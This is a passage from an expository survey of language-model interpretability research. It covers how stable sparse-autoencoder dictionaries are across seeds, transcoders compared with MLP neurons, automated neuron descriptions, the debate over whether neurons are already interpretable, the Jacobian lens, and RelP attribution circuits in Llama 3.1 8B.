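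For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,072 entries each shared only 30% of their entries. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, two dictionaries of 32,768 entries each shared 42%, and about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of eight others. The overlap increased with longer training but decreased with larger dictionaries, which is a problem for attempts to reach a complete list of features by adding entries.

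The unmatched entries are often readable. One in Pythia responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, against an average of 0.72, on a test of whether a language model can use the description to tell which texts activate the entry. A single dictionary therefore leaves out readable entries that another run would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be read as a list of the features the model truly uses.

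Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About half the entries were stable and a tenth were unstable. They then deleted random entries of each kind, including four times as many unstable ones because these activate less often. Deleting the stable entries still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable entries tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words.

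Unstable entries may also be different descriptions of the same thing, just as different pairs of axes can correctly describe the same flat surface. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in one plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 directions in nearly every run. The entries for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs broadly agreed on the plane. In GPT-2, the unstable entries from different runs also spanned closely matching regions. This agreement makes it less likely that each run misses large parts of what the model represents. It doesn't justify treating individual entries as natural units, and the researchers caution that some unstable entries may have other causes.

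The design of the dictionary matters as well, as Gerasimov and colleagues found when they compared several on the same layer:

| Design | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

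Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity at once. Paulo and Belrose had also found that dictionaries with an L1 penalty agree better across seeds, but the table shows that they are less accurate. With TopK, the share of unstable entries levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens, so more training doesn't eliminate them. Pooling the entries of several runs, keeping the most reproducible ones and briefly training the result produced a more stable dictionary that explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. These percentages are not comparable with the 30% for Llama 3 8B, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

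### What the reconstruction leaves out

In most layers, the size of the remaining error can largely be predicted from x, which would not be true of random noise. Random noise would be less worrying, as would rare features that a bigger dictionary would pick up. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error in the Llama Scope dictionaries and a similar collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the size of the error from x. On activations they had not used for the fit, the formula explained roughly 80% to 95% of the variation in size, except in the first and last few layers.

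They also used a linear formula to predict the error's direction as well as its size. For the Gemma dictionaries, this recovered between 15% and 72% of the error. The recoverable part shrank as dictionaries grew, as one would expect if it contains features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the rest of the error stayed about the same size even when the number of entries grew enormously, as long as the number of active entries per token was fixed. Small and large dictionaries also tended to reconstruct the same tokens badly.

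This stubborn part affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added it back to the reconstruction, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. They also tried a slower, more thorough way of choosing the active entries, which reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely reduced the stubborn part. One possible reason is that some of the model's activity is not a sum of a few directions, in which case no dictionary of this type could capture it.

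The evidence for a constant remainder comes only from Gemma 2, and in some other Gemma layers the remainder shrank a little as the dictionary grew. Llama Scope has only two dictionary sizes per position, too few to establish a trend. The error measured in Llama 3.1 8B has structure, so a circuit built from dictionary entries needs an extra component labelled "error". Nobody has described what that component contains.

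### Entries that split, absorb and mislead

Larger dictionaries often divide a general entry into several specific ones, which researchers call splitting. Zhengfu He and colleagues looked at a Llama Scope entry that activates on historical events harmful to humanity. Its 24 nearest neighbours in the larger dictionary for the same layer covered related topics, with wars, pandemics and financial crises in different clusters. The larger dictionary also had an entry just for Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller ones was a general entry for historical movements. They take this as evidence that larger dictionaries discover new features. It also means the number of features found in a layer depends partly on how many entries the researcher chose.

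Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". Training can build the L direction into the "lion" entry and leave the general entry inactive on "lion", because this lowers the sparsity penalty. If the two directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, two separate entries give an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry pointing halfway between them reproduces the same sum with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, in general, when one feature occurs only together with another, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty while keeping reconstruction perfect, so training favours it. Someone who sees the general entry labelled "begins with L" would not expect it to miss "lion", and the usual scores would not reveal the gap.

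How often absorption occurs depends on which part of the model the dictionary is trained on. Paulo and Belrose found none in their MLP dictionaries, though they note that the available test was designed for the residual stream. The overlap between seeds also changed in ways they would not expect from absorption, so they doubt that it is the main reason that runs differ.

A readable entry may also reflect nothing the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports this problem, and Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced it with GPT-2. They gave the network random weights, so it had learned nothing, and trained dictionaries on its activations in the usual way. Many of the entries still received high scores for their descriptions. This is probably because even a random network gives different tokens different activations, so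 an entry can respond to one word and be easy to describe.

Stability across seeds did distinguish the trained GPT-2 from the random one. The trained network had a large group of stable entries over a wide range of similarity thresholds, but this group collapsed in the random network. A good description alone is therefore weak evidence that an entry reflects something the model has learned, and an entry that also recurs across runs is a better candidate.

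### Transcoder entries that match neurons

The case for learned dictionaries assumes that neurons are poor units of description. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested how much transcoders add to the neurons that a model already has. To compare the two, they needed an input direction for each neuron. When the gate of a neuron is wide open, its activation is roughly

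(g · x) × (u · x)

This is large and positive when both readings are positive, so x must point roughly along g + u. It is large and negative when g · x is positive and u · x is negative, so x must point roughly along g − u. Each sign, or pole, of the neuron therefore has its own input direction, and the output direction is d for the positive pole and −d for the negative pole. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a transcoder entry as a match if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the same neuron.

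The study covered 13 open transcoders, or sets of transcoders, for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with one to 27 billion parameters. In seven of them, matching entries made up more than half of all entry activity in the second half of the model. For the smaller Llama Scope transcoders, the share was 34%. The share depends on the threshold and the layer. With a threshold of 0.6, in a layer two thirds of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, it was 65% in the smaller transcoder and 59% in the larger one. In most of the models, matches are less common in early layers.

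Shabalin and Piotrowski then repeated the seed test on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, using their own TopK transcoders. Of the 32,768 entries in one transcoder, about 9,800 recurred in a second run, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. In a transcoder with a million entries, only 22,000 recurred, which is close to the number of neuron poles in the layer (20,480). The entries that did not recur had moved much less from their random starting weights, which helps explain why they depend on the seed.

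Shabalin and Piotrowski write in their paper's summary that only entries that match neurons correspond reliably to something in the MLP, but their appendix limits that claim. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,144 entries, about 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 matched a neuron. At least 54,000 recurring entries therefore did not match a neuron, and the researchers do not know what those entries are.

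They also checked whether transcoders calculate in the same way as the MLPs they imitate. A transcoder can produce similar outputs on ordinary text and still react differently to a small change in the input. The researchers therefore measured how strongly each output number changes with each input number in both the transcoder and the MLP. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two resulting tables of slopes had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The similarity was the same when they used only the transcoder's dictionary entries that match neurons, and about 0.05 when they used only the other entries. Most of the transcoder's similarity to the MLP's local behaviour thus comes from entries that copy neurons. The test covers only very small changes, so the other entries could still be useful for describing larger ones.

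A direct replacement test also favoured neurons. For each token, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neuron poles in a layer, typically 32 to 128, and set the others to zero. This worked badly until they trained a linear correction for each layer's output. With the correction, the model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original than with transcoders, across several model families. Transcoders still explained more of the variance. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders capture improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

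That comparison somewhat favours neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the correction has about 6.6 million weights per layer and was trained partly to minimise KL itself, while the open transcoders received no such tuning. The comparison does show that a few dozen neurons per layer carry most of the information needed for the next token, but not that people can read those neurons. Their strongest activations were about as easy to tell apart as those of transcoder entries, but the neurons did worse across the full range of activations.

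Transcoders were clearly better than neurons at detecting very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and looked for the transcoder entry or neuron in the first six layers that best detected each pair. They then checked whether the text that activated it most contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of pairs with transcoder entries and for practically none with neurons. The advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, one design succeeded for 21.7% of pairs and a plain TopK transcoder for only 2.6%.

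A transcoder can also combine neurons that each respond to several things into an entry that responds to only one. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A transcoder for that layer has an entry that responds to "red" alone, and its output direction is close to a weighted sum of four neurons' directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest initialising a transcoder with the neurons' own directions. Transcoders trained this way reached the same accuracy faster and had many more entries aligned with neurons.

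Their results apply to MLPs. Dictionaries are harder to replace in the residual stream, which has no neurons to use instead. Feucht and colleagues found 28 MLP neurons for addition in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, which can be used to check a dictionary's entries. The larger Llama Scope transcoder has 87 entries that write strongly to the directions for the sum, and 63 of them have output directions close to those of the addition neurons. Subtracting the contributions of all 87 lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, almost as far as removing the 28 neurons did. Subtracting only the 63 lowered it to 75.2%. The other 24 probably carry part of the sum too, since accuracy fell much further when they were subtracted along with the 63. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead consider them artefacts of incomplete training, and subtracting them alone had no noticeable effect.

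## Describing every neuron

Neurons, unlike dictionary entries, are parts of the model itself, so a catalogue of them doesn't depend on the outcome of training a second network. In October 2024, the research organisation Transluce released descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) explains the method. The catalogue describes each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, which gives about 917,500 descriptions. It is a direct attempt to meet the second standard of understanding, describing every part, but it leaves out the attention heads.

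The text that activates a neuron most positively is often related to the text that activates it most negatively. For example, one neuron has its strongest positive activations on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra", and its strongest negative ones on places in the Pacific Northwest, including Portland and Puget Sound.

### How Transluce wrote and scored the descriptions

Choi and colleagues ran the model on a million chats and a large sample of web text, and recorded which excerpts activated each pole most. They gave 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the most strongly activated tokens marked, to an explainer, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that they had fine-tuned for the job. The explainer wrote a short description of what the marked tokens had in common. It produced 25 candidate descriptions for each pole, working from a varying choice of excerpts.

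A second model, the simulator, is used to choose the best candidate. From a description and a new excerpt, it predicts how active the neuron will be at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The candidate's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The test uses 20 excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. The random excerpts lower the scores of descriptions that are too broad, because a simulator given a description such as "technical terms" will predict activity in many places where there is none.

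The choice among candidates matters a great deal. The excerpts for neuron 8883 in layer 31 are in English, Russian and Italian and have no common topic. Five of its candidates received these scores:

| Candidate description, in short | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical terms or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
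| Tokens with certain capital letters | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |

The simulator is a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model whose neurons it predicts. The catalogue cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. A human expert who did the same work for 100 neurons took 3.6 minutes for each. At that pace, covering both poles of every neuron would take about 55,000 hours.

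### What the scores mean

On those 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The expert, who was one of the researchers, could revise each description after seeing its score but tried only about three versions per neuron, while the explainer tried 25. Neurons that were hard for the explainer to describe also tended to be hard for the expert.

A correlation of 0.61 means the predictions account for a little over a third of the variation in activation (0.61² ≈ 0.37). Correlation also ignores scale. If every prediction were half the true activation, the score would still be 1, but a model running on those predictions would receive only half of each neuron's contribution. Leo Gao's replacement test is therefore stricter than the correlation test.

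Some of the 0.61 may also come from links between wording and activation that mean nothing to a human reader. Choi and colleagues warn that the simulator could have learned such links because they trained it on descriptions from a similar explainer. When they used an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the simulator, the scores fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The drop doesn't prove that the problem is real, because a fine-tuned simulator should be better at its task anyway.

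The average score of the catalogue's descriptions falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises again. In layers 14 to 18 and the last two layers, the scores form two separate groups, so each of these layers has some neurons with good descriptions and others with poor ones.

The main weakness of the descriptions is that they cover only the strongest activations. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the neurons with the most influence on an answer were active at lower levels, which the descriptions may not fit. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content. Each excerpt has at most 65 tokens of text, so the method would have trouble recognising a neuron that tracks something over several pages.

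*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) starts from a neuron's weights, which avoids the choice of excerpts. The method multiplies a list of weights by the model's output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a few related tokens stand out sharply, the weights probably encode one concept. If not, an algorithm looks for a nearby direction where they do, hides the tokens it has found and searches again, 50 times in all. A language model then describes each direction, using its top tokens and some text that activates it.

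Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In layer 18, 71% of the directions passed a simple check, compared with 25% of random directions. To pass, text written to match a direction's description had to activate the neuron more than unrelated text did. The combined descriptions of a neuron's directions won head-to-head comparisons two to three times as often as descriptions based on the strongest activations, including the kind Transluce produces. This suggests that the catalogue leaves out much of what many neurons respond to. It doesn't establish how many unrelated concepts a neuron has, because the researchers fixed the number of searches in advance and several directions may represent closely related concepts.

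### From 1.7% to 90%

The evidence on neurons looked much worse in 2023. A paper by the AI company Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The same year, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's neurons and simulate their activations. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, recalls in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of those neurons counted as interpretable by the team's most generous measure.

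The essay argues that this pessimism was mistaken. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size of Llama 3 8B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata cannot yet explain the other 2% to 4%.

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, tools and criteria, so the change between them cannot be read as progress on a single scale. OpenAI's descriptions had an average score of 0.151. When Choi and colleagues at Transluce gave their explainer the excerpts in OpenAI's older format, the scores were lower than with their own format but still above 0.151, so better prompting accounts for only part of the improvement. The rest could come from the newer model, the text or other differences in the set-up.

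Under the superposition hypothesis, the features that share a neuron can be unrelated, as long as they rarely occur together. Cammarata's larger claim is that neurons look polysemantic because they instead grow into adjacent meanings during training. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

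The essay's most detailed evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that supplied some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After improvements to the architecture, with the same network size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one type of car, but did not combine unrelated things. If language models behave the same way, neurons in Llama 3 8B should cover broader categories than those in Qwen3-32B, but no comparable audit of Llama 3 8B exists.

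Knowing how a neuron developed during training makes it less mysterious, but not simple. A description of the "do it yourself" neuron still has to mention both the letters and the phrase, or it will fail to predict some of the activations. Researchers also risk finding connections too easily, because with enough imagination they can link almost any two concepts. Watching a neuron during training, as Cammarata did, is a better test than inventing an explanation afterwards.

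The 90% estimate also depends on judgement. Cammarata writes that it changes with the threshold for counting weak activations and with what counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One reader might call this one job with related offshoots, and another might count three jobs. Some of the neuron's other apparent jobs turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat". Cammarata's tool missed this connection because it looked only at the preceding text.

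### Tests on a newer Qwen model

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote. It covers a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture of experts. Llama 3 8B has one MLP in each layer, but a mixture of experts has many small ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. A shared expert processes every token.

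Tigges and colleagues first tested how much the weak activations matter. At each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, the increase would be 0.058, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability.

That is a small average increase in loss after removing so much. But most tokens in ordinary text are fairly easy to predict, so the average can hide serious damage to a rare skill. The result also doesn't show that the weak activations do nothing in the full model, since removing them together raised the loss by 2.9%. The percentage also excludes the shared expert, which the researchers left unchanged.

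Tigges and colleagues next examined what each neuron does in the network. They took many occasions when a neuron was active, traced which earlier components had driven it and which later ones used its output, and grouped occasions with similar patterns into modes. A neuron that responds to several topics may have only one mode if the network always uses it the same way. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for instance, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

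AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways.

In the detection test, another model read a description and judged whether the neuron would activate on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the non-activating passages were random text. This test is easy because random passages seldom have anything to do with Colorado. Passages about Utah or Denver would be harder to judge. An accurate judge can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a neuron activates strongly on one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the passage activates the neuron. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly identify 95 of the 100 activating passages, but it would also flag 4,995 of the others.

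The simulation test comes closer to Gao's replacement test. The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then inserted activations that a model had guessed from the neuron's description. The guesses undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. For example, if removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that could be undone, the guesses would lower the loss by about 0.058. This is impressive for a few sentences of English, but it applies only to strong activations and to the removal of a single neuron. Nobody has reported what happens when guesses replace the activations of every neuron in the model at once.

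The third test was to write new text that would activate the neuron. Some of this text produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Success is good evidence that a description captures what activates the neuron most strongly, because the new text did not come from the examples used to write the description.

Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range, and that descriptions are also most precise there. They do not claim equal success for the remaining 94%. This matters for a complete account because a neuron that is only weakly active can still contribute something on nearly every token, and thousands of such contributions may add up.

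### How many neurons a token needs

The Goodfire sparsity result comes from one model with an unusual design. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, like Llama 3 8B, meaning that every neuron processes every token. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%.

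Larger dense models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed per token still rose:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
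| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Granite model is about the size of Llama 3 8B. If Llama also needed 170,000 neurons, that would be 37% of its total, nearly five times the 7.8% in Goodfire's headline result.

Counting the shared expert also raises Goodfire's own percentage. The Qwen model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, though 12% is enough to stay within the same limit if the neurons of all the active experts are ranked together.

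The router complicates the comparison further. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. For example, an expert that receives mostly computer code will have neurons that seem to specialise in code. When the study replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. This explanation may not apply to Goodfire's model, which the study did not test and in which the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

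These counts are evidence against the idea that a model uses only a few neurons at a time. They are weaker evidence against Cammarata's main claim, because a network could use 170,000 neurons on a token even if each had one readable function. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

The counts also depend on the method. The neurons with the largest activations are not always those with the largest effect, and the loss reflects everything that goes into a prediction, including grammar, topic and style. Shabalin and Piotrowski needed only 32 to 128 neuron poles per layer with their linear corrections, or at most about 4,100 in a model with 32 layers. Their count may be so much lower because many weak activations together produce a fairly simple shift, which a correction can approximate without a description of each neuron. Anyone explaining the original model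 would still have to say where that shift comes from.

### Reading what a neuron adds

The tests so far mostly start with the text that activates a neuron. One can also look at the direction d that the neuron adds to the residual stream. The simplest way to interpret d is to multiply it by the model's output matrix and see which tokens score highest. This method, the logit lens, assumes that later layers leave d unchanged, even though 20 layers may still process it.

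The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes those layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic in July 2026. Its main ingredient is a table of slopes, called a Jacobian, which gives the change in each number of the final stream when one makes a tiny change to each number of the stream at an earlier layer. The slopes differ from text to text, so the method averages them over many prompts and positions. It then calculates

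token scores = output matrix × average Jacobian × direction

The highest scores belong to the words that the direction makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text.

The logit lens and the J-lens can give different words for the same neuron. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the output matrix maps the first to "dog" and the second to "cat". A neuron adds (1, 0), so the logit lens gives "dog". If later layers, on average, cancel that increase and add twice as much to the second number, the direction arrives at the output as (0, 2), and the J-lens correctly gives "cat".

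*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the calculation takes one ordinary run of the model per prompt, plus one backward pass for every number in the stream. For Llama 3.1 8B, that would be 4,096 backward passes per prompt, but researchers need to build the lens only once for each model.

The J-lens has several limitations. Because it uses slopes, it describes the effect of small changes, but a strongly active neuron can make a large one. Averaging may also hide a direction that means one thing in legal documents and another in recipes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that the lens reads single tokens, although many concepts take several. It also reports that the results are noisy in early layers and show little more than the next output in the last layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the useful range was from about 38% to 92% of the way through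 the model. Some token positions also add a lot of noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, propose the J++ lens, a revised version that sorts activations into clusters, computes slopes for each cluster and largely discards those that give poor readings.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the J-lens to reconsider the old objections to neurons. Some of their evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model the Transluce catalogue covers.

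Their first example is neuron 2760 in layer 28. It activates on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model's output towards "John". It does so through its negative pole, because its gate is open only when its activation is negative. Transluce's description of when this neuron activates does not mention John. Looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron can make it seem polysemantic even when its output has a single clear meaning.

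Shone and Dunlap's first general finding is that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Because this is a percentage of cases, it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. The input side also remains unsolved, since someone who knows that a neuron adds "John" still cannot list all the situations in which it will do so. But the finding removes one serious worry, that each time a neuron activates, it adds a mixture of unrelated concepts that later layers must separate.

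Shone and Dunlap's second finding is that neurons' outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model when moved to other layers. If each layer used its own code, a direction that means "John" in layer 28 could mean something else in layer 15, and people would need 32 separate glossaries. The finding fits the design of the residual stream, because a later layer receives whatever earlier layers have added and has to be able to use it. However, the finding does not extend to the whole model, and the J-lens is also least reliable in early layers.

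In the second part of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (2026), Shone and Dunlap also try using neurons to detect harmful text and to steer a model.

### Describing a neuron and explaining its use

Cammarata's essay attracted wide attention and some sharp criticism, which MIT Technology Review reported on 19 October 2026. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of that article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

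Potts's objection is somewhat weaker now, because the study by Tigges and colleagues, which appeared three weeks later, supports parts of the argument with measurements. But the study does not reproduce the 90% estimate, and it covers a different model.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right despite seeming to conflict, because they measure different things. Cammarata estimates how many neuron poles have one recognisable main job, while Hilton is talking about how much of a model's working people understand, for which ARC has a very strict standard. Similarly, someone might recognise nearly every word in a foreign textbook but follow almost none of its arguments. Cammarata also told the magazine that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

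Describing neurons one at a time can miss what they compute together, as the addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B show. Feucht and colleagues found 28 of these neurons. A catalogue could accurately describe one of them as active when both numbers are even, but that description would leave out the angle that the neuron's group computes and the later step that turns the angle into a number.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they write that their catalogue covers "the what, not the how". Explaining how the model reaches an answer requires finding out which neurons were decisive, what activated them and which later components used their output. Arora and colleagues have shown that this is possible for single tasks, using circuits of neurons about as small and faithful as circuits of dictionary entries. Researchers can use the descriptions to see what the parts of a circuit might be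 doing. Explaining the whole model this way would be a far larger job, since Llama 3 8B has about 102 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and the earlier neuron in each pair could in principle influence the later one. Shone and Dunlap's third finding, that a fact usually depends on many neurons with related meanings, suggests that even a one-word answer can involve many of these connections.

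## Tracing how the model recalls a fact

When asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives "Austin" a probability of about 96%. It could get there in two steps, recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Descriptions of single neurons can't show which it does, because that depends on how neurons use each other's output. Arora and colleagues therefore traced the answer back through the network, scoring first the neurons and then the connections between them.

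### Scoring every neuron in one backward pass

To find the neurons that matter, researchers use a backward pass, which is also a standard step in training. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, calculating how much the output would change if each internal number changed slightly. A single pass covers every neuron at every token. Switching off each neuron at each token to see whether the answer changes would be more direct, but with 458,752 neurons and a prompt of 20 tokens, it would take about nine million runs.

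A slope measures the effect of a tiny change, so using it to estimate the effect of a large one can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose an attention head already gives 99.9% of its weight to "Dallas". Slightly changing the scores that produce that weight would make almost no difference, so their slopes are close to zero, even if the model would get the answer wrong without them. An older method, integrated gradients, averages the slopes at several points between a baseline and the neuron's actual activation. It needs several backward passes (ten in the tests of Arora and colleagues), and the results can still be noisy.

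Arora and colleagues use RelP, short for relevance patching, which they and another group developed at about the same time. RelP runs the model normally and then, during the backward pass, treats three things as constants:

1. The attention weights. If a head gave 0.3 of its weight to "The" and 0.7 to "parents", it keeps those weights whatever else changes.
2. The number by which each rescaling step divides the stream.
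3. The factor 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) in each neuron's Swish function.

The only nonlinear step left is the product inside each neuron, where the method needs a correction. Suppose a neuron's two readings of the stream are 2 and −3. The fixed factor is 0.88, so the activation is 0.88 × 2 × (−3), or about −5.3. Multiplying the stream by the slopes credits this product twice, once through each reading, for a total of about −10.6. RelP halves the slopes at this point, so the total is again about −5.3. With this rule, the credit that flows into a neuron always equals the credit that flows out.

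A neuron's score is its activation times its slope. If the activation is 4 and each extra unit would add 0.2 to the output, the score is 0.8. For pairs of sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", the researchers use the difference between the two activations instead. A neuron with activations of 4 and 1 then scores (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.6, and a neuron with equal activations scores zero.

Connections get scores in a similar way. If a later neuron has a score of 0.8 and an earlier neuron supplies 1 of its 4 units of activation, the connection between them gets a quarter of that score, 0.2. To count only direct effects, the researchers block any influence that passes through the MLPs in between. The neurons and connections form an attribution graph, a diagram that links the input tokens to the important neurons and those neurons to the possible next tokens.

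These scores don't guarantee that switching off a neuron would have the predicted effect, because doing so would also change the attention weights and gates in later layers, which RelP holds fixed. Arora and colleagues therefore use RelP only to choose the circuit, then test it on the unmodified model. RelP also did well on a public benchmark for ranking whole attention heads and MLPs. Its error, averaged over five tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, was 0.08, matching the best earlier method, while a random ranking scored 0.74.

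### A test on subjects and verbs

Before turning to facts, Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The sentences follow four templates, some with a distracting noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb must agree with "secretaries". About 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. The same neuron at two different tokens counts as two.

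Some earlier studies treated the 4,096 numbers that an MLP adds to the stream as its "neurons", and concluded that neurons make poor circuits. Circuits built instead from the 14,336 activations inside the MLP were about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the model applies Swish and the product to each activation separately, so single activations can specialise. Each of the 4,096 output numbers is a mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The researchers found the same pattern in two Gemma 2 models.

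A larger circuit of 500 neurons for the "secretaries" template shows roughly how the model does the task. At "secretaries" and "near", the important neurons are mostly in the middle layers and respond to whether the subject is singular or plural. Neuron 4140 in layer 17, for example, responds to plural nouns in both English and Russian. At "cars", the last token before the verb, the important neurons are mostly in the final layers and favour either the singular or the plural verb.

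Two hundred neurons is far fewer than the 170,000 per token that inneratom-ai found Granite 8B needs to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. The agreement test requires fewer because it measures only the difference between two forms of one verb. It also fixes the other neurons at their average activations instead of switching them off. Those averages still contain information common to the test sentences, including that a verb should come next. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between "has" and "have" when the other information about the sentence is already supplied.

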